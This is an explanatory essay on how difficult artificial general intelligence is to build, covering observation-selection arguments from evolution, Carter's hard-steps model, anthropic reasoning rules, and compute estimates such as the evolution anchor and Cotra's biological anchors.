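# How hard is general AI to reach, and what could computation or nanotechnology achieve first?

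## What the arguments claim and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. People have argued for half a century about how hard it would be to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible long before engineers achieved it, and brains likewise prove that intelligence is possible. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom quote the comparison in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which examines how strongly the evolution of intelligence suggests that engineers can build it. Others think the comparison is too optimistic, because AGI may depend on luck that evolution had and engineers may lack, far more computation than anyone owns, or ideas nobody has had yet.

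Each of these views implies something about the world before AGI. Suppose AGI requires an amount X of some resource, such as computing power, and the supply grows gradually. Then the world will first go through a period when it has half of X, or a tenth of it, and no AGI. If X is modest, that period will look much like the present. If X is a trillion times what the largest projects use today, then for a while people will have a hundred billion times today's computing power but no AGI, and they will surely use that power for other things.

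In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, the philosopher and AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) remarks that people by default picture AGI arriving in a world basically like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. Kokotajlo's list of changes that might come first includes much cheaper computing hardware, narrow AI tools that speed up research, and nanofactories, which would build products by controlling matter at the molecular scale.

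The inference can also count against a claim that a technology is hard to reach. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), an essay on what people could build with a trillion times more computing power, argued that forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computation it would require. They should then ask what else somebody could build with that much computation. They may find an easier route to the same result, in which case the original estimate was too high.

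The inference can fail in two ways. The resource may arrive in a jump, so that there is never a period when the world has slightly less than X. Or the resource may have no other use, as with expensive chips that suit only one AI design.

The length of the period depends on the rate of growth as well as on X. If the supply multiplies by g every year, growing from X/k to X takes log k / log g years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had recently improved tenfold every 6.7 years, and at that rate the last thousandfold increase before X takes about twenty years. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation behind the most compute-intensive AI models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes a little over four years.

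### Three ways for AGI to be hard

The argument from luck starts with a gap in Moravec's reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution produces human-level intelligence on perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life. Observers will find that evolution produced their own ancestors whichever hypothesis is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produced observers get observed. So the fact that humans evolved does not by itself show that human-level intelligence was easy to evolve.

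If Hard Intelligence is true, engineers must either find the rare design by insight or search for it on a scale far larger than evolution on a single planet. Without such insight, the luck hypothesis suggests a long period in which computing power is enormous but AGI is still absent. What machines can do in that period depends on which steps in the evolution of intelligence required luck. In a set of slides, Shulman observes that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Evolution could apparently cover that distance without much luck. Any hard step (a required step whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable) would then lie either between the crow's level and the human one, or further back, in the brain plan of the shared ancestor. In the first case, machines should match clever animals well before AGI.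 In the second, engineers who try to evolve minds from scratch could stall much earlier.

AGI could also be hard simply because it takes a great deal of computation. Reaching it would then take a long time but wouldn't depend on luck. This version gives the clearest forecast of the period before AGI, because computing power has so many other uses. If the requirement is enormous, a world just short of meeting it would for some time have had narrow AI, engineering simulation and automated design far beyond anything that exists now.

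A missing idea is a different sort of obstacle. If AGI depends on one, it could arrive next year on existing machines or in a century, and we can infer almost nothing from the difficulty of the idea about how much computing power will exist by then. The idea might even reduce the computing power AGI needs. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read less, and would learn and reason better. If he is right, today's data centres may already be larger than AGI requires.

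Kokotajlo uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which large numbers of computers could run powerful AI as soon as somebody writes the software. If the idea needed for AGI comes late, there will probably be an overhang, and AGI could then spread very fast. In the opposite case, a "hardware underhang", researchers know how to build AGI before they have the machines for it, and a successful project cannot quickly copy what it has built.

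The three kinds of difficulty overlap because computation can substitute for insight. With enough computation, a programmer who lacks the right design can search automatically through a vast number of designs, or in the extreme case rerun something like evolution. Kokotajlo concludes that some amount of computation would obviously suffice, and that the real dispute is whether that amount is "large but not too large". Nobody knows how much computation would make up for a missing idea. Under Hard Intelligence, with one success in 10^1000 planets, no one could ever have enough to succeed by blind search.

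### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. Shulman and Bostrom use "human-level" AI to mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They do not expect a machine to be exactly at the human level in every domain, since software is already far ahead in many. OpenAI has long aimed at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase from its charter that Carl Franzen quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). "Most" is weaker than "virtually all", so a system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at a large minority of the things people do with their minds.

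Some researchers define AGI without requiring human-level intelligence. Musser explains that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore argues that AGI arrived with language models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His claim therefore concerned both the model's abilities and the definition of AGI.

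Kokotajlo uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not the AI is general.

The design of molecular machines shows how an AI could be transformative without being AGI, or the reverse. Kokotajlo imagines a program that generates engineering designs, tests them in very detailed simulations and keeps the best, and suggests that it might help people design nanomachines. If those machines changed manufacturing as much as steam power did, the program would be transformative AI, even though it could not write a letter or argue a legal case. An AI that could do all three tasks, but cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run and existed on only a handful of custom-built computers, would be AGI, but employers would go on hiring people.

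### Measuring computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as one multiplication. The number of FLOP in a job measures its total work, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine does that work. The Japanese K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom describe as the most powerful in the world when they wrote, could do about 10^16 FLOP per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could have done about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of running nonstop. That is roughly the total OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, the language model that many of these arguments use as a baseline.

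The totals vary so widely that writers compare them by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Twelve orders of magnitude ("+12 OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title) is a factor of a trillion.

Only estimates exist for the training compute of today's most advanced models. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably passed it. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to calculate a figure of this size. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, and three months at 40 per cent of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Axios reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra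 as the product of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, but the report gives no total in FLOP.

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Arden Berg and Anson Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled its chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. The run would take the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, which is more than New York City uses on average. Of the two largest totals in the table, 10^35 FLOP is the budget in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, and 10^41 FLOP is the evolution anchor, an estimate of all the neural activity in evolutionary history.

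| Training run or estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | about 2 |
| Grok 4 (2025), the largest known to Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | nearly 4 |
| Largest models of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | about 4 |
| Hypothetical US national project (2027) | 2 × 10^29 | about 6 |
| Kokotajlo's thought experiment | 10^35 | 12 |
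| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 18 |

If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Nesov's figure, they would reach 10^35 FLOP in about eleven years and 10^41 in about twenty. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, since a run of 10^35 FLOP would use half a million times as much compute as Berg and Ho's national project.

Physical totals also leave out the improvement in methods. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. The gain is the factor by which developers using the older methods would have had to scale up to get the same performance, a definition from Epoch AI's researchers that Redwood Research adopts in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

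The distinction matters for the figure of 10^35 FLOP because Kokotajlo's essay assumes the algorithms of 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year. If that range has held since 2020, six years of gains would multiply efficiency by between 64 and 47,000. The largest runs of 2026 are eight orders of magnitude short of 10^35 FLOP in physical compute, but would be only three to six short in effective compute, a wide range because the efficiency gain is poorly known.

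### The five positions

Five positions have come out of these arguments, and a person can hold several of them at once.

One argument is that evolution reached human intelligence by luck. The physicist Brandon Carter raised this possibility in the 1980s, and Shulman and Bostrom worked it out for the case of AI without endorsing it. Another argument is that general intelligence needs far more computation than anyone has used. The main work on this is a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On Kokotajlo's reading, Cotra's best guess in 2020 gave roughly even odds that transformative AI would take more than 10^35 FLOP with the methods of the day. Bach and Ben Goertzel, both pioneers of AGI research, maintain that essential ideas are still missing. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Kokotajlo takes nearly the opposite view, giving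 a 90 per cent probability that a trillionfold more computation would have been enough for transformative AI even with the ideas of 2020. The last position is that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, could come before AGI. The engineer Eric Drexler made the technical case that such machinery is possible, and Kokotajlo counts nanofactories among the developments that might arrive first.

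## The case that evolution reached human intelligence by luck

Moravec's comparison with flight is one version of a more general argument that engineers can probably build what evolution has built. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced this argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

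Shulman and Bostrom break this into smaller claims to show how much it takes for granted:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

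Together these claims imply that engineers will build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first claim as well established and grant the fourth. Most of their paper concerns the step from "evolution did it" to "it was non-hard for evolution", which people can easily take without noticing.

A variant of the argument relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. Engineers could run something like natural selection on fast computers until it produces intelligence. But this also assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, rather than a fluke that a rerun would not repeat.

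### Why success on Earth proves so little

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates the problem with a barn that is losing wheat. The owner thinks mice and rats are equally likely to be the culprits, sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the only trap available was too small for a rat, it would probably have caught a mouse whichever animal was taking the wheat, so the catch is almost no evidence that mice are the culprits.

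Earth's example can mislead us in the same way. Human-level minds may evolve on most planets with life (Non-hard Intelligence) or on only one in 10^1000 (Hard Intelligence). In either case, the only planets with anyone there to look are those where such minds evolved.

The bias affects only evidence about things observers need in order to exist. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins evolved sonar, but people could have existed in a world without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it here makes the second theory a hundred times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence here does not shift the odds in this way, because every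 planet with observers has it.

### Carter's coincidence

When intelligence appeared is more informative than the fact that it appeared. Carter noticed that life on Earth had taken about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, which is surprisingly close to the Sun's total steady-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, whereas stars age slowly because gravity is weak, so Carter saw no reason why the two processes should take similar lengths of time.

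Carter's explanation starts from the average time a planet like Earth would need to produce a scientific civilisation if its star never died. Nobody knows how to calculate this time from biology, so it could be almost any length. If it were much shorter than the star's life, civilisations would normally arise while their stars were young, and humans would be very unusual latecomers. If it were about the same as the star's life, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that it is much longer. On most planets, the star then dies before a civilisation arises. The few that succeed have no reason to do so especially early, so their inhabitants will typically find that a good part of the star's life has gone.

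The argument against intelligence being very easy to evolve is strong. If intelligence required a single event with a constant chance per year and an average wait of half a billion years, only about one planet in 6,600 would still lack it after 4.4 billion years, which is roughly how long Earth took to produce it.

The argument is much weaker against the hypothesis that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve. Suppose intelligence takes 3 billion years to evolve on average and a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion. Then intelligence evolves on 84 per cent of planets, and on 8 per cent of those it appears after the first 4.4 billion years. If intelligence is so improbable that it evolves on hardly any planets, it appears that late on 20 per cent of the planets where it does evolve. The timing on Earth therefore favours extreme difficulty over moderate difficulty by a factor of only 2.4.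 To reject moderate difficulty, Carter has to rely on his view that unrelated timescales seldom match.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends that view with an example from physics. The length of the year depends on gravity, while the half-lives of radioactive atoms depend on nuclear forces, and only 38 of about 3,000 known half-lives lie between a tenth of a year and ten years. The analogy is fair only if evolution's waiting times could also have fallen almost anywhere across an enormous range, and nobody knows whether they could. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats humanity's late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely leads to intelligence, which seems right. Whether the two timescales are independent is also disputed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that humans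 came late because Earth's surface first had to become habitable for complex life.

### Why all hard steps take about the same time

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a series of steps, some of them hard. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) explains hardness with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy for someone with hundreds of throws, but hard for someone with only a dozen.

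Suppose n hard steps must happen in order within a habitable period of length T. Step i has a constant chance of 1/aᵢ per year once the previous step is complete, so its average wait is aᵢ years. The probability density of a wait of length tᵢ is (1/aᵢ) × e^(−tᵢ/aᵢ).

Because the step is hard, aᵢ is far longer than T. For any wait that fits within the habitable period, the exponent is therefore close to zero and the density is nearly constant at 1/aᵢ. So a very improbable event is about as likely to happen in the first million years of that period as in any later million.

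The density for a whole set of waits is the product of the separate densities, 1/(a₁a₂…aₙ). This is the same for every set of waits that fits. To find the chance that all n steps are complete by time t, multiply it by the volume of all sets of waits that add up to t or less, which is tⁿ/n!. So:

chance of finishing by t = tⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…aₙ)

Now consider only the planets that finish by T. Dividing the chance for t by the chance for T removes everything except the times:

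chance of having finished by t, given success by T = (t/T)ⁿ

The difficulties a₁ to aₙ have dropped out completely. They determine how rare success is, but have no effect on when it comes.

A successful history divides T into n + 1 intervals: the n waits and the time left after the last step. Every division is equally likely, so the intervals all have the same average length, and because they add up to T, that average is T/(n + 1). Cutting a stick at n random points gives the same result. With two hard steps in 5.5 billion years, each step takes 1.8 billion years on average in successful histories, even if one has an expected wait of a hundred billion years and the other a hundred trillion.

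Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, makes this easier to picture. A person has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, and the average times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. Hanson, an economist, calculated what the rare successful hours look like:

| Lock | Normal average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
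|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take roughly their usual time. The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but someone who saw only the successes could not tell them apart. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts, but success would be some 90 million times rarer than with the five-dial lock.

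Evolution's hard steps, or "locks", might include the origin of life, sex and large brains. If all three were hard, the fossil record cannot show which was hardest, because it records a successful attempt. The gaps between these steps are equal on average but can be uneven in any single history. In Hanson's model, the typical scatter of a gap is at least 76 per cent of its mean.

The mathematics of this model is sound, but whether it describes the history of life is uncertain. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each of which would on average take far longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 3 × 10^13 cells, so at least one cell often acquires all of them. The risk of cancer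 rises with a power of age, as the model predicts, and researchers sometimes use that power to estimate the number of mutations.

### How the time left limits the number of steps

The brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, according to current estimates. If the whole habitable period is 5.5 billion years, humans appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80 per cent of it. With seven hard steps, the chance that a planet that completes them all while habitable would have done so by then is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of steps.

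| Hard steps | Average time left after the last one (billion years) | Chance of finishing within 4.4 of 5.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 14 | 0.37 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.001% |

If evolution had needed fifty hard steps, nearly all successful planets would have finished with little time left, but Earth had over a billion years left. Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven hard steps. This is a soft limit, since an outcome with a 21 per cent chance is not very surprising. The usual 5 per cent standard would rule out only fourteen or more.

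The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how much time Earth is thought to have left. In 1983, when Carter thought that Earth had as much time ahead of it as behind it, he inferred just one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the steady progress he saw in the fossil record had led him to expect many. By 2007 climate models had reduced the estimated time remaining to about a billion years, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five or six. Hanson and colleagues also use the 0.4 billion years or so between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing. If that is a typical gap between steps, it suggests twelve or thirteen of them, while the time remaining suggests about four. They settle on six, with a plausible range from three to twelve.

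The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps occurred recently. Suppose there were seven and the last was the emergence of modern humans. The other six would then be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 per cent, and the chance for the last 100 million years is about 13 per cent. The hard-step model, or at least this version of it, is therefore incompatible with the view that human intelligence needed a long run of lucky breaks after the first primates.

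None of this puts an upper limit on how hard the steps were. Seven steps could produce the odds in Hard Intelligence, one in 10^1000, if each had roughly one chance in 10^143 of happening in the time available. The timetable would be the same if each step had one chance in ten.

Shulman and Bostrom chose an extreme number to make the logic clear, but astronomical observations don't require odds that low. Hanson studied the "Great Filter", whatever prevents dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly across the universe. He found that eleven steps with average odds of one in a hundred, or one in 10^22 overall, could explain why we see no such civilisations. The total also accounts for the risk that a civilisation destroys itself before it spreads.

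More seriously, the model cannot detect a step that evolution gets only one chance to pass. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of early nervous systems. Suppose these evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare design can later develop into a human-level brain. Whichever design comes first takes over the available niches and shuts out the rest. Nearly every planet would then be permanently unable to produce human-level intelligence, while the few that started with the rare design would evolve at the normal pace. Intelligence could therefore be extremely rare without changing the dates in our fossil record.

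Other complications matter less. If a step includes a fixed delay, such as the time oxygen takes to build up in the atmosphere, less time remains for the hard steps, so the limit on their number is tighter. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. Planets where intelligence evolved would then tend to be those that got through the vulnerable steps quickly, so a count of hard steps based on Carter's original model would be too low. Shulman and Bostrom think the correction is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

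The model also makes it hard to explain why humans appeared so early. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available, so with seven steps a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 128 times as likely to complete them. Stars lighter than the Sun last longer and are far more common. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain humanity's early date by supposing that expanding alien civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Alternatively, the planets of small stars may be bad places for life. But the mismatch could also reasonably count as evidence that there weren't several hard steps.

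### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The argument so far treats Earth as a random example of the planets that produced observers. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right, and the disagreement matters a great deal for Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing all this, discover that your room is one of the first ten, and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

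Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your "reference class", the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin fell heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it fell tails, only 1 per cent of people are. So if you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

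Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you see the room number, you should therefore consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end at even odds.

Shulman's slides make SIA more intuitive with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one listener if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Critics of SIA can accept this but still reject the analogy, because a listener who gets no call still exists and could have noticed the silence, while someone who never existed couldn't have noticed anything.

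Applied to evolution, SSA gives the result that Carter's mousetrap suggests. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members come from planets where evolution succeeded, whether such planets are common or almost non-existent. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't change the odds of Hard Intelligence. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance beforehand should still give it 10 per cent, unless they have other evidence, such as the timing of human evolution or the separate evolution of clever animals in several lineages.

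SIA gives a drastically different answer. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes it 10^1000 times as likely relative to Hard Intelligence as it was before. Even if biologists found evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, a believer in SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to one. Shulman and Bostrom remark that this person should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence.

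SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what humans see: an old planet and no sign of aliens. This does not imply that intelligence is as easy as possible, because if civilisations usually arose within a few hundred million years, few would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. The best fit is intelligence that takes several billion years and arises fairly reliably. SIA is also compatible with intelligence some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a few advanced civilisations might run huge numbers of simulated minds with experiences like ours.

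The obvious objection to SIA is that it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom concede that its grounds are "seemingly almost a priori". The confidence it gives also depends on how extreme the rejected hypothesis is. If they had defined Hard Intelligence as one success in 10^2000 planets, SIA would have counted against it by another factor of 10^1000, without any new evidence about evolution. SIA has similar effects outside biology, since anyone who gives any nonzero probability, however small, to a world with infinitely many observers like us must then be certain that it is real.

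SSA also has a problem, because its results can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. For example, if you count only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads. SIA avoids this problem, which is one of its attractions.

Philosophers have not settled whether to accept SIA or SSA, so it would be unwise to dismiss Hard Intelligence on the strength of SIA alone. But SSA is not a reason to believe in Hard Intelligence, because it only removes what had looked like decisive evidence against it.

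### From hard for evolution to hard for engineers

Under Hard Intelligence, even an extremely powerful computer could not reach general AI by blind search. If a computer could simulate the whole history of life on a trillion planets every second, and ran for the present age of the universe, it would get through about 4 × 10^29 planets. It would need to simulate something like 10^1000. The remaining routes are insight and copying a brain that already works.

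Carter's argument, even if sound, does not show that engineers are in this position. Its conclusion is that civilisations are rare, and they could be rare because of the origin of the genetic code or of complex cells. Hard Intelligence is a much more specific claim about algorithms for intelligence. Carter's first guesses for the hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and only the second has much to do with AI. As Shulman observes, programmers already have computers and do not need to design multicellular life.

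Even if the brain's evolution included a hard step, that would be a problem for AI only if what is hard for evolution is also hard for people, which is often false. Carter noted that no known organism has freely turning wheels, and guessed that evolution would need at least as long as Earth has existed to produce them, and probably very much longer. People have made wheels for thousands of years. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as other examples. Natural selection can keep a change only if it helps the organism that carries it, so it has great difficulty with inventions that are useless until they are nearly complete. An engineer can plan such an invention and keep working through years of useless prototypes.

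Still, evolution had some advantages over engineers. It ran an immense number of trials over billions of years, in a real environment that it did not have to build. With fission, people could make up for having fewer trials because they had a theory they could use to decide where to look. Evolutionary history cannot show whether they have, or will soon have, a good enough theory of intelligence to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom make the corresponding point about optimists, who need evidence from outside the evolutionary argument to be confident that programmers will find clever tricks. Anyone confident enough of that does not need the evolutionary argument, since clever programmers might solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution.

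Unlike evolution, engineers can also study a finished example of intelligence. Neuroscientists can dissect animal brains, and engineers can borrow what they find. At the extreme, engineers could use brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a scanned brain, to reproduce evolution's lucky result without repeating the search. AGI could then be possible even if Hard Intelligence is true, with progress limited by scanning and simulation.

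When the lucky step occurred also affects how much warning people would have before human-level AI. Suppose the step was an early brain design that happened to scale well, and everything from worms to humans followed without much trouble. Engineers who reproduced that design would have done the hard part, and Shulman points out that little time might then pass between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI at the human level. If the lucky step instead came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, that interval could last decades.

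## The case that general intelligence needs far more computation

If luck played little part in evolution, engineers with no theory of intelligence could build AGI by repeating evolution on a large enough computer. The computation this would take is a rough upper limit on what AGI needs. If AGI needs anywhere near that much, it is a long way off.

### The cost of simulating every nervous system

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to reproduce the evolution of intelligence, leaving out most of the history of life. Programmers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, so the evolution that matters may have begun with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. This greatly reduces the number of organisms to simulate, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, compared with about 10^19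 insects.

They then count neurons instead of animals, because when a programmer evolves minds on a computer, testing each candidate takes the most computation. Testing probably means running the candidate's brain while it develops, learns and acts. If every insect had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small sea creatures gives a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, which is less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

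The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did. The table shows the product of these numbers.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second to replay evolution in a year | Total FLOP for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
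| Simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end does not. Even at one FLOP per second for each neuron, their inputs give 10^34. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to use only one operation every 17 minutes of simulated time. The published lower figure therefore looks like a slip and is about a thousand times too low.

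The correction makes repeating evolution look somewhat further off. If computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, as the paper assumes, they will take about 100 years to get from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP per second to 10^31. Reaching 10^34 will take 120 years, and reaching 10^44 nearly 190.

### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) An anchor is a quantity from biology that serves as a starting point for guessing how much computation training will take. For the evolution anchor she multiplied three numbers:

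- **Creatures alive at any time:** 10^21, roughly the number of nematodes, which are tiny worms.
- **Computation per creature:** 10^4 FLOP per second. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this allows a little over one operation per synapse per second.
- **Time since the first neurons:** 10^16 seconds, or several hundred million years.

The product is 10^41 FLOP. Worms are a reasonable stand-in because our ancestors were tiny for much of this time, and the population of tiny animals has probably stayed fairly steady. Even now, by her figures, seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each do slightly less computation in total than all the nematodes.

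This number is a total, while the range of 10^31 to 10^44 is a rate, so we can't compare them until we choose how long the computer runs. A machine that performs 10^34 FLOP per second for a year does 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total, so the evolution anchor is just below the lowest estimate in the table. Completing 10^41 FLOP in one year would take a machine running at 3 × 10^33 FLOP per second, and completing it in ten years would take a machine a tenth as fast.

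The two estimates agree at the low end, even though one counts insects and the other worms. Both low-end figures assume that neurons take very little computation to simulate. If evolving a mind required the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail, it would take at least a hundred thousand times more computation. Even 10^41 FLOP is nearly 80 trillion times Nesov's estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

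### The other anchors and the date of 2052

Cotra estimated how much computation would be enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Evolution was the highest of her six anchors, at 10^41 FLOP, and she did not expect transformative AI to need that much.

The anchor that requires the least computation is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems needed far more practice than people. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience at the video game StarCraft II. She also ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and discounted totals up to 10^27, since companies would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation. This raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

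Three more anchors come from neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to do about as much thinking as a person does in a second. Her central guess was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and her central guess was 3 × 10^14. The term K × P^α gives the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

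H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It was her biggest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. But transformative AI might need abilities such as learning a new skill over several months, and then a single training example could take months of experience. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a short-horizon total of 10^31 FLOP is enough for about 30 million years of experience, and a long-horizon total of 10^38 FLOP is enough for about 300 trillion years.

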